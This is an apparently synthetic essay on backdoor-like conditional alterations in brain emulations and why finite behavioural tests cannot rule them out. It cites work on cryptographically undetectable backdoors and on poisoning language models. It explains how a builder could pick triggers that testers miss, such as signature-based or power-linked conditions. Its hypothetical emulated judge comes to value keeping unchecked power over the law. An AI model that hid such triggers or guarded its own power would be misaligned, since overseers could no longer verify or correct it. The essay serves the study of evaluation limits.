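# Hidden conditional alterations in emulated minds and the limits of testing

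## What would it mean for an emulation to be altered only under rare conditions?

A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that would think, remember and choose as that person does. Nobody has built one of a human being. People are interested in the idea partly because they hope to outlive their bodies and partly because trusted copies of people could be useful in a world with powerful AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions two such uses before turning to nearer-term questions. Emulations might take part in a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible, or they might serve as a reference for what human values are. Either use would go badly if the emulation's values differed from those of the original, the biological person whose brain it copies.

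An emulation might share the original's values in nearly every situation but depart from them in a few that might never arise during testing. Such a change is called a conditional alteration because it shows only when a certain condition, the trigger, holds. Machine-learning researchers use the word "backdoor" for hidden behaviour that a model's maker has tied to a trigger. The idea that emulations could be altered this way is an inference from what people have done to AI models and how they expect to build emulations.

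### From a brain to a running model

Emulating a brain involves scanning it, reconstructing its wiring and running the resulting model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that begins with a living animal. Researchers record its neurons firing and sometimes switch chosen neurons on or off to see the effect. After the animal dies, they fix its brain chemically, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. To run it, modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses, set the numbers in those equations, and couple the model to a real or simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out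 movements.

Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that in September 2026 their team and its partners released the largest brain map so far. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. They write that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach".

A builder has the most freedom when setting the emulation's parameters. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but omits how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the neurons. In the simplest whole-brain model of the fly, every neuron has the same properties, and a single constant, which the modellers found by trial and error, scales all the connections.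 Recordings of the living brain narrow the choice of parameters, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that many degrees of freedom remain where there are no recordings. It seems to follow that a builder could change how an emulated person behaves without contradicting any connection in the scan, though nobody has tried it.

Following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulations from emulations. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches the outputs of its target but need not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions,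 it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

By this standard, a project that Stanford University announced in November 2026 aims at a simulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. One of the project's instruments is functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen and flow and cannot resolve single neurons. A model trained on such data can learn patterns of brain activity, but the data do not record the wiring behind them.

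The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons steering a simulated body that walks, grooms itself and feeds. Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to mind uploading, objected that much of this behaviour comes from the body model, whose built-in gait and stabilisers can turn even random signals into what looks like a fly walking. Eon Systems concedes that its engineers chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that learning, hormones and internal state are largely missing.

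The same difficulty applies to people. Questionnaires, tasks and interviews compare outputs, so a perfect result on all of them proves only that the model is a good simulation over the range tested. The right internal machinery doesn't guarantee a good likeness either. Zanichelli and colleagues list minimum requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation, including an accurate connectome, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting systems of chemical signals, but they add that a model could meet them all and still be unfaithful. A conditionally altered emulation might also meet them, because nearly all the causes of its behavior would be the original's, with one added or changed.

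### Why an AI might be the builder

AI already does much of this work. Januszewski and Jain describe neural networks that trace cells through the microscope images, and they want to cut the years of human effort that still go into verifying the result. For the male fly, 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the proofreading alone at 44 person-years. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons, so proofreading one at the same rate would take more than 20 million person-years. If anyone ever makes a human emulation, software will have done nearly all of the tracing, and people will have looked at only samples of it.

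AI has begun to help run emulations as well. 新智元 also reports that a graduate student, with GPT-6 Astra as his only helper, used the fly map to steer a virtual insect in Minecraft two days after the map was published. The AI made modelling decisions that a neuroscientist would once have made, but the result was far from an upload. Mineault found that most of the fly demonstrations whose code he could examine do not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and he says nobody has uploaded a fly.

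In *Faithful simulation* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined telling a general-purpose AI to upload a particular human and run the upload faster than real time. The upload can't match the human exactly, because the brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until two runs diverge. Some differences must therefore be allowed, and the problem is to specify which. Yudkowsky would not allow, for example, a tiny systematic skew in how the AI models serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, that turns the human into a psychopath.

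One could ask the AI for an *adequate* simulation, meaning one that is nearly as valuable to use as the real person. But then the AI has to know what people value, which is a large part of what they wanted the upload for. Yudkowsky hopes instead for a standard of *faithfulness* that would require less knowledge of human values and would exclude the serotonin error, along with many changes nobody would mind. He also wants the AI to apply this standard without running whole brains, because millions of ten-second trial runs might amount to creating and killing millions of people. He would prefer tests on neurons, synapses and perhaps a pair of cortical columns (small repeating units of the cortex), though he worries that small local errors can add up if they are all in the same direction.

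Serotonin is a good example because it bears directly on temperament and motive. One of Mandelbaum's main complaints in *Everything and More*, a philosophical critique of whole brain emulation, is that the connectome contains no serotonin, dopamine or other neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how neurons respond and how strongly they affect each other. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists mapped in 1986, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. In humans, serotonin, testosterone and cortisol all help predict aggression. A builder working mainly from a wiring diagram would have to get this chemistry from another source.

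Yudkowsky's faulty upload is a psychopath all the time, so a few conversations might be enough to expose the fault. If the fault took effect only in certain circumstances, those conversations could seem normal.

### What the tests cover

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), Charl Linssen and Randal Koene of the Carboncopies foundation propose batteries of tests at two levels for comparing an upload with its original. The tests of the neural network measure firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations between cells, repeated patterns, synchrony, and responses to stimulation. They catch technical faults, such as simulation time steps that are too long, which make neurons fire together when they should not. This effect fades as the steps get shorter.

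For the person, they use existing psychological tests: mazes and mental rotation, peg boards, memory for figures and sequences, vocabulary and storytelling, planning puzzles, and the Stroop test, in which the subject names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They add tests of social understanding and prosocial behaviour, questions about private memories, and aptitude tests in the person's own profession. The emulation should match the original's profile rather than score highly, so if the original has dyslexia, the emulation should too.

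No standard battery exists at either level, and Linssen and Koene hold that even a comprehensive one is a "necessary, but not sufficient" criterion of fidelity. They reason that nobody knows which tests are indispensable, which overlap, or what scores are good enough, and that people will disagree about which evidence to trust. These problems would arise even if the builder had nothing to hide. Their list also covers abilities much more fully than values, and nothing on it places the subject in a position of power.

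They expect some change in any case, because leaving a biological body could well shift a person's personality, needs, desires and goals. They therefore see a case for running a first battery of tests straight after the upload, before the new life has had its effect. This makes sense if the purpose is to isolate copying faults, but tests run that early would miss any change that depends on long experience.

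### Three faults

Because chaos rules out an exact match, we have to compare probabilities. Let p(a | x) be the probability that the original person takes action a in situation x, and let q(a | x) be the same probability for the emulation. The situation x includes both what is happening around her and her own state. In a faithful emulation, q is close to p in every situation.

Random error makes q differ from p by varying amounts and in no particular direction. Missed synapses are a likely source. Linssen and Koene point to signs that the map of a fly larva's brain omits some connections, and they warn that similar omissions in a person's map could erase or distort memories. A broad battery of tests has a fair chance of detecting such errors if there are enough of them, because they occur in unrelated places.

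A general shift in personality moves q away from p in roughly the same direction across most situations. Yudkowsky's serotonin skew would do this, and so might the experience of being an upload. Larger shifts take fewer tests to notice.

With a conditional alteration, q equals p outside some set of situations T, the trigger, and can differ from p by any amount inside it. How easy the alteration is to find depends on the trigger rate ε, the probability that one test session contains the trigger, and not on the size of the change. A mild change of mood in a third of all sessions is much easier to find than a complete reversal of values in one session in a million.

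Such a fault can be accidental. A builder might fit the model to recordings of a calm brain and get the chemistry of extreme stress badly wrong, making the emulation inaccurate only under that stress. Deliberate faults are harder to detect because a builder who knows the test battery can choose T to lie outside it, while accidental faults aren't designed to avoid the tests.

### The judge

Suppose a judge with thirty years on the bench and a reputation for restraint consents to be uploaded, and an AI builds the emulation. The emulation decides mock cases as she would, remembers her first clerk, gets irritated at the same kind of advocate and makes the same mistakes on memory tests. It differs from her in one respect. When the emulated judge holds power that nobody can check, so that no court can overrule her and no operator can remove her or switch her off, she comes to care more about keeping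 that power than about the law.

During testing she never holds such power. The examiners can end the session whenever they like, and they could hardly give her real power to find out whether she deserves it. But if she passes, her record is a reason to trust her with more authority. So the trigger can be almost absent from the tests but present every day once she has the post. A low ε therefore doesn't mean the alteration will rarely take effect in use.

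Unchecked power is only one kind of trigger. The most familiar kind from computing is a secret phrase, which is very unlikely to come up by chance and lets anyone who knows it set off the change at will. A date can set off the change without anyone's help, but testers who control the emulation's clock and calendar can at least try different dates. A social position such as the judge's has no fixed wording. She might infer it from many ordinary facts about who answers to whom, without any single sentence in her input stating it.

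Triggers can also be inside the emulation, such as the number of years it has lived since the upload, prolonged exhaustion, or the level of a simulated hormone. Testers who vary only the questions may never produce these conditions. Normal brains depend on internal state too. Eon Systems points out that a real fly responds differently to the same stimulus depending on its hunger, arousal, mating state and recent history. It is conjecture for emulations of people, but a person's values might likewise come to depend on her internal state through mechanisms that every brain has, in which case the emulation would have no obviously foreign part.

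### The argument

The judge's case rests on several separate claims, some much easier to defend than others.

1. Humans cannot follow everything the builder does in turning a scan into a running emulation. This matters less if checks on how the builder worked can replace inspection of the result.

2. The builder could tie a change in the judge's values to a trigger and leave the rest of her conduct as it was. With no emulation to try this on, the nearest evidence is what has happened when researchers gave AI models hidden triggers.

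3. Any test battery is finite, and if ε is small enough the battery will probably not contain the trigger. How much a pass proves is then a question for statistics.

4. Therefore a pass does not show that the judge will keep her values when the trigger holds.

5. Testers who do not know the trigger cannot find it by choosing their tests better. A cleverer tester might prove this wrong, even if all she has to go on is inputs and outputs, the only things that count under a standard proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

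6. If the trigger did occur, observers would not reliably recognise the change as an alteration. That depends on whether anyone could tell it from the ways in which power, age and experience change ordinary people.

7. Structural inspection, the direct examination of the emulation's parameters, code and internal activity, would not expose the alteration either. This is the premise to attack for anyone who thinks that inspecting the structure would settle the matter.

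8. Therefore, unless checks on the building process succeed where tests and inspection fail, nobody can rule the alteration out.

9. An alteration that nobody can rule out makes it unsafe to give the judge unchecked power. This fails if people can make a hidden alteration harmless without finding it.

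## How much does passing a finite battery of tests prove?

A test battery can expose a conditional alteration only if at least one session contains the trigger. Suppose every session contains it with probability ε, independently of the rest. One session misses it with probability 1 − ε, and m sessions all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^m.

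If the judge's examiners give her 1,000 sessions and her trigger turns up in one session in a million, their chance of meeting it is about 0.1%. To raise that chance to 95%, they must bring (1 − ε)^m down to 5%. For small ε, (1 − ε)^m is very close to e^(−mε), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so they need about 3/ε sessions, or 3 million here. That is about 340 years of the judge's subjective time if each session lasts an hour and they run without a break.

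| Trigger rate ε | Chance that 1,000 sessions meet the trigger | Sessions needed for a 95% chance | Subjective time at an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | 300 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Doctors use the same rule in the other direction. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) considered surgeons who report that their patients have never had a certain complication. After n operations without it, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 3/n, provided n is above 30. A surgeon with 300 clean operations can exclude a risk above 1%, but not one of 0.5%. Likewise, 1,000 clean sessions exclude a trigger rate above 0.3%. This is useful because it rules out general shifts in personality and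 many copying errors.

The formula underestimates the testing needed if either of two assumptions fails. The first is that the examiners recognise the change whenever it appears. If they notice it only one time in ten, the effective trigger rate is ε/10 and they need 30 million sessions. The second is that every session has some chance of containing the trigger. If the judge's values change only after she has lived twenty years as an emulation, ε is zero in a battery that follows her for a month, and more sessions of the same kind will never find the change.

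### Rare in the tests, common in office

A trigger might not matter much if it stayed as rare in later life as it was in the tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies triggers that become common. In one example, the makers of a self-driving car test it on a set of drives with hardly any snow, and a buyer in a snowy region then meets snow on almost every trip. The makers tested the car in one mix of conditions and sold it for use in another, even though nobody hid anything from them.

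Let δ be the probability that the trigger occurs in use. For the judge, whose trigger is unchecked power, δ could be close to 1 while ε is close to 0, and better sampling of ordinary court work would not reduce the difference.

Srivastava asks how accurately a tester can estimate the harm a system will do in use, when the system is either safe or identical to the safe one except under the trigger. Let L be the extra loss the trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive tester draws m sessions at random from the test conditions. However she turns the results into an estimate, her expected error for at least one of the two systems is no smaller than

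(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose ε is one in a million and m is 1,000. Suppose also that the trigger holds in half of the judge's cases in office (δ = 0.5), and that under it the altered judge decides every case wrongly where the faithful one would decide none wrongly (L = 1). Her true rate of bad decisions is then either 0 or 50%, and Srivastava's lower bound on the examiners' error is about 12.5 percentage points. The two judges nearly always produce the same transcripts, so the examiners must give both the same estimate. Their best choice is 25%, which is off by 25 points either way, so the real limit is about twice the one Srivastava proves. After 3 million sessions, Srivastava's bound falls to about 0.6 points.

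An adaptive tester chooses each question in the light of earlier answers and can ask anything at all. Her expected error in the worst case is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

To prove this, Srivastava scatters the trigger over all possible inputs by a random rule, so that every question, however cleverly chosen, has the same chance ε of hitting it. With the judge's figures, the bound is 0.000025 percentage points. This bound has ε where the passive bound has δ, because a randomly scattered trigger is on average as rare in office as in the tests.

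So the adaptive result does not cover the judge. It shows that ingenuity does not help an examiner find a trigger that has no pattern, but the judge's trigger has one, and an examiner who guessed it could build sessions around it. Srivastava has to give someone a secret key to get a trigger that is common in use and that no feasible questioning could find.

All these bounds concern systems that Srivastava constructed to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava says explicitly that they imply nothing about typical trained models. The construction also requires the altered system to behave exactly like the safe one whenever the trigger is absent. It is unknown whether any builder could alter a person that precisely. If the change affected the judge's ordinary conduct even slightly, her examiners would have more evidence than the formulas assume.

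### Two claims about batteries

People who say that tests cannot rule out an alteration may mean that for every fixed battery, some alteration passes it. This is easy to prove, since an alteration that takes effect only in situations outside the battery will pass.

Or they may mean that a single alteration could pass every battery that anyone could feasibly run. This claim is much stronger and doesn't follow from the elementary one, because every battery could miss some alteration without any single alteration passing them all. Taken literally, it is also false, since any alteration fails a battery that happens to include its trigger. The claim must therefore be limited to batteries that testers could devise without already knowing the trigger, and its defenders must explain why testers couldn't work the trigger out.

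Testers can partly counter the elementary version by drawing the battery at random after the builder has finished. The builder then cannot fit the alteration around the battery and must rely on a low trigger rate, which is usually enough. An alteration with a trigger rate ε of one in a million passes about 999 of every 1,000 random batteries of 1,000 sessions. This is sufficient for the third step of the argument about the judge, where the claim is only that the battery will probably miss the trigger.

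Exhaustive testing would settle the question wherever it is possible. A device with twenty switches and no memory has about a million settings, and a machine can try them all. But a person with a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be sent 10^400 different hundred-word messages, most of them gibberish, and their reply to any of them depends on what they have lived through. The problem would be smaller if the emulated judge answered only a fixed list of questions, each time from the same saved state and with the same random numbers. Trying every question once would then be a complete test, but it would also give the examiners all her answers, so they would have no reason to run her again.

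Unless they test every case, testers must assume that the cases they tried represent the ones they didn't. This assumption often holds for physical structures: a bridge that holds a hundred tonnes will hold fifty. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why it fails for programs. A small change in a digital system's input can abruptly change its behaviour, and failures come from particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. Brains may be easier to test, since most people grow irritable gradually. But an emulation is also a program, and its builder could add a threshold at which its behaviour changes sharply.

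### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers debated this question in the early 1990s, when regulators wanted flight-critical computers to fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the formula above, replacing ε with p, the probability that the program fails on one input. They consider a system allowed a 10^−9 probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so testers would wait an average of over a million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

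Finding and fixing faults and then extrapolating the improvement would not solve the problem either. Using data from an earlier experiment on six programs, Butler and Finelli projected how many faults someone would have to remove to reach the target. For one program the answer was 23, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Rare faults also occur in practice. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

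Engineers also tried having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, their small failure probabilities multiply and the system becomes extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of that assumption, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous errors than independent failures would produce. Similarly, several AIs could each build the judge from the same scan, and their results could be compared. This may be a good idea, but nobody could multiply the AIs' failure probabilities without first showing that they fail independently.

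The aircraft engineers had an easier task than the judge's examiners in one respect. The faults they were looking for were accidental, and they could at least try to make the tests resemble real flights. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that there was no known way to use it to work out the figure for another environment. The examiners have to make that kind of inference if they want to know how the judge behaves when nobody can stop her.

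### What a pass does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. To get the odds that the judge is altered rather than faithful, multiply the odds before testing by

P(pass | altered) / P(pass | faithful).

If the trigger never came up, the altered judge and the faithful one behaved alike in every session. They were equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and passing doesn't change the odds that the judge was altered.

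Examiners will not usually know whether the trigger came up. If a faithful emulation always passes and an altered one passes unless a session contains its trigger, then passing m sessions multiplies the odds of alteration by (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the chance that a session contains the trigger. If that chance is one in a million, 1,000 clean sessions multiply the odds by 0.999, which leaves a 1 in 100 probability of alteration at about 1 in 100. Three million clean sessions would multiply the odds by 0.05 and reduce the probability to about 1 in 2,000.

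Passing the tests can even make a rare alteration slightly more probable. Suppose the examiners start by giving a 10% chance to a fault that shows in one session in ten, a 1% chance to an alteration that shows in one session in a million, and an 89% chance to a faithful copy. A thousand clean sessions all but rule out the common fault. Its 10% goes to the other two possibilities in proportion to their starting probabilities, so the rare alteration rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The examiners can rightly be much more confident in the judge as a whole, but they have no more reason than before to rule out the rare alteration, which worries them most.

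How much a passed test proves depends almost entirely on what the observer believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. An observer who began in complete ignorance of the failure rate should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of completing the next 1,000. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours can conclude that the program has an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed that before the test.

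Statisticians also disagree about how to represent ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on cases where no failure has yet occurred, notes that different supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting advice. It recommends putting all the available information into the starting belief, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For the judge, most of that information is about the builder, including how its developers trained it, what it might gain from a loyal judge, and who was watching. Psychological tests on the emulation provide very little of this information.

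### Testing copies

Emulations would have a great advantage over human candidates because testers could copy them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects that people would give copies of a saved emulation "exhaustive psychological testing", put them in staged situations and watch their software directly. Every copy of a saved state has the same motives, so a fault found in one copy would be present in all of them.

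A thousand copies of the emulation, each running a thousand times faster than a biological brain, would finish the 3 million one-hour sessions in three hours. The 340-year duration is therefore no longer an objection in itself, though the computing might be very expensive.

The builder can easily counter this by making the trigger more specific. Adding one independent condition that is true in one session in a thousand lowers ε from one in a million to one in a billion and lengthens the three hours to four months. A second such condition lengthens the four months to about 340 years. But a very specific trigger will rarely hold in later life either, unless the job itself brings the conditions about or somebody can produce them on purpose. Unchecked office does bring some conditions about together, so a builder would have a reason to choose conditions of that sort.

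Resetting also helps. A copy that starts afresh each time cannot learn the battery or remember being caught, and testers can change one detail of a situation while holding everything else fixed. But resetting also returns the emulation to the same internal state each time. Millions of sessions that all begin on the morning after the upload provide no evidence of how a judge would behave after thirty years as an emulation. To test that state, testers must let copies live through the thirty years, which takes eleven days if the copies run a thousand times faster than life. They also need enough such copies, living in enough different ways, for the sampling formula to support their conclusion.

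Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. A person who spent an hour on each session and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years to check 3 million sessions. Butler and Finelli raise the same problem with accelerated testing of software, where checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, though they accept that testing can succeed for slow systems that testers can run quickly. An emulated judge who gives a few rulings a week might be such a system. If an AI checks the answers, the examiners have to trust that AI. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, observe that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt is now whether the test equipment and the means of checking answers are completely trustworthy. They add that they never meant to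 set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can gather about it.

An emulation is correct if it behaves as the original person would, but she can't sit through 3 million sessions, let alone start each one fresh. In most of the situations the copies face, nobody will know what she would have done.

Testing also raises an ethical question about the copies. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, Anders Sandberg thinks researchers should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. On that assumption, the three-hour test includes 340 years of somebody's experience and 3 million deletions.

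Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma who goes through such a programme. A company composes her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she has no single original. It stages situations that pit her values against the interests of humanity, lets her believe she has escaped into the real world, and offers her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. She lives through about 10 million subjective years before customers can use her under supervision, and her copies go through about 10 billion more before general release.

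Bradley and Saad count ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma. Several of them follow from thorough testing. To learn how she would act if she were unobserved and free, testers must watch her without her knowledge and deceive her into believing she is free. Deleting a copy looks like destroying a person. Bradley and Saad reject the defence that the company is only protecting humanity, because Emma poses no immediate threat during testing and the company created whatever danger there is. Causing suffering is probably the hardest of these wrongs to avoid. The company puts Emma through exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold, and anyone checking whether exhaustion or extreme stress is the trigger would have to exhaust and distress the judge repeatedly.

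Unlike Emma, the judge consented to her upload, and she might consent to the tests as well. Her consent would matter, but it is less clear that she can consent on behalf of a copy who wakes up in the middle of a staged bereavement and wants to leave. Shulman points out that views on deletion vary. In a survey of philosophers, over a third thought or leaned towards thinking that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds a view of that kind may regard deleting an hour-old copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. A judge who did would be a much better subject for mass testing than one who did not, although her view would not make the hour itself less unpleasant.

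### Trust in ordinary people

This argument may seem to apply equally to human judges, whom governments also appoint on finite evidence. Thirty years on the bench is about 60,000 working hours. If a judge had no serious lapse in that time, the rule of three excludes only lapses more frequent than one in 20,000 hours, or one every ten years. The original judge has never held unchecked power either. If a finite record is good enough for her, it is fair to ask why it isn't good enough for her emulation.

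Part of the answer is that nobody designed a human candidate to pass. Ordinary people have hidden weaknesses, some of which appear only when they gain power, but those weaknesses didn't develop in response to the selection panel's questions, whereas a builder might design an alteration with the questions in mind. Spies are the human exception because they prepare for vetting, and an agency would be foolish to rely on interviews alone to catch them.

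We can also judge a human candidate using evidence about other people. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers trust a new product partly because it belongs to a population of similar products with a known record. They note that the sample may mislead, or the new product may not belong to the population. Of the billions of people who have lived, a great many have held power, and historians have recorded how it affected them. The original clearly belongs to that population, and her emulation does too if it is faithful, but its faithfulness is the point in dispute.

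Otherwise its population is the set of emulations built by that AI. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance that it succeeds again as (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the first human emulation, n is 0 and the chance is one half. After nine successes it would be 10/11, but a success here means an emulation that stays faithful in untested situations, and no one would have established that for the first nine.

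The objection does hold for accidental faults in undemanding jobs. An emulation that drafts contracts under supervision, made by a builder with no reason to tamper, is fairly similar to a new employee with good references. The objection holds less well for the judge, because she would have a kind of power that people do not trust even the best human judges with, whose power is limited by courts of appeal, colleagues and a retirement age.

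## Could a cleverer tester find the condition?

A tester who could work out what the trigger was likely to be would not have to wait for it to come up, which takes luck or a great deal of time. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page about faithful simulation, Paul Christiano suggested a standard that relies on such a tester. A model of a person is adequate if it is hard to distinguish from the person by inputs and outputs alone. To define "hard", he would have a modeller try to fool an equally competent distinguisher. Researchers have trained image generators this way, with one network producing fake photographs, another trying to tell them from real ones, and each improving as the other does.

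Behavioural testing is probably at its strongest with a distinguisher, because there is no fixed set of tests that a builder could plan around and nobody has to specify in advance which features of a person matter. Chaos may make the emulation's answers differ from the original's, but this doesn't matter as long as nobody can tell from the answers which is which.

Christiano's key requirement is that the distinguisher can learn to detect the differences that matter. He thought a powerful agent could probably do this easily if the difference was really important, but he guessed that Yudkowsky would call it "way too hard to count on".

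Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he might be less pessimistic than that. He considered the approach promising, partly because adversarial training had worked for neural networks. He also thought it very possible that a whole simulated human would be faithful if a reasonably smart tester couldn't detect any expected differences in the behaviour of cortical columns. But he saw three ways the approach could fail. An AI that must leave no differences it knows about might avoid learning about the inconvenient ones. An AI that isn't allowed to run thousands of simulated people and compare them with thousands of real brains might miss small errors that together cause an 80% chance of schizophrenia. Or an equally smart distinguisher might always be able to tell a simulation from a brain, especially if the simulation is fast enough to be useful, in which case faithful and unfaithful models would both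 fail.

The modeller isn't keeping a secret from the distinguisher in any of these cases. Equal competence means that the distinguisher can work out whatever the modeller can work out, but the modeller may still know things the distinguisher doesn't. A builder who wanted to hide a trigger could exploit that.

### A trigger that works like a signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of customers. But the company could run a private side business telling customers how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

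They call a backdoor undetectable if no feasible computation can tell whether a model came from the honest training procedure or the dishonest one. For a tester who sees only inputs and outputs, let h be an honest model, h′ an altered one, and A any feasible testing procedure, adaptive or not, that ends with a verdict. The difference

|Pr[A returns "altered" for h′] − Pr[A returns "altered" for h]|

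must then be negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other fixed power of n, where n is roughly the length of the maker's secret. "Feasible" means that A's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), then for every training procedure there is a way to make altered models that are undetectable in this sense. Even a tester who can question the honest and altered models side by side has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. In the judge's case, it would not help the examiners if the original judge sat beside her emulation and answered every question herself.

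If the trigger is a valid digital signature, a tester without the private key used for signing can't feasibly produce it, however cleverly she chooses her questions. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, so the altered model can still detect the trigger.

Someone who has watched many triggers take effect still can't make a new one, just as seeing valid signatures on other files doesn't help a forger sign a new one. But the judge's examiners would need only one trigger to know that she was altered. If they had recorded one that depended only on the input, they could play it to a fresh copy of the emulation and see the change.

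A tester has no practical hope of finding the condition by blind search. A 128-bit secret, a common length for cryptographic keys, has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A sequence of ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 has about thirty times as many. At a trillion guesses a second, trying all 2^128 values would take about 10^19 years, roughly 800 million times the age of the universe. A search a million times faster would still take about ten trillion years.

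The builder's advantage is knowing a secret, and a tester doesn't remove that advantage by being equally intelligent. Suppose the builder and the tester are two copies of the same AI. If the builder takes its secret from a random-number generator, the tester can guess it no better than anyone else could, however intelligent both copies are. In Christiano's contest, the altered emulation would pass as adequate, and the contest would give the builder no reason to remove the alteration, because it penalizes only the differences that the distinguisher finds.

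Christiano also considered letting the distinguisher request simulated measurements of the simulated brain, but doubted that this would help. Measurements taken while the trigger is absent would probably look normal. Other theorems apply to a tester who can read all the parameters.

### Triggers that a model learns from examples

The maker still has to get the secret into the model, and the usual method of planting backdoors can't do it. In most experiments on language models, researchers install a trigger by poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair trigger inputs with the unwanted behaviour and letting the model learn the rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a rule that enters training only through the labels on examples cannot be both easy for the attacker to install and infeasible for a defender to reconstruct.

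In the proof, V is the trigger rule, so V(x) is 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker's training procedure takes examples labelled by V and produces a model that misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally elsewhere. Anyone can use that model to classify a new input by running it and checking for the misbehaviour. The training procedure is therefore a way to learn V from labelled examples, and the resulting classifier is exactly as accurate as the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can run the same procedure and recover V. If V is infeasible to learn, as a signature check would be, the attacker's procedure can't learn it either, and the poisoning fails.

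Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker trained each model to answer certain lists, called triggers, with a fixed hostile phrase. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both rules made half of all possible lists triggers.

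With 10,000 trigger examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's models, with the same number of labelled examples, reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both sides stayed within two points of the 50% that guessing would give. The attacker's models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples because they had memorised many of them, but they had not found the rule.

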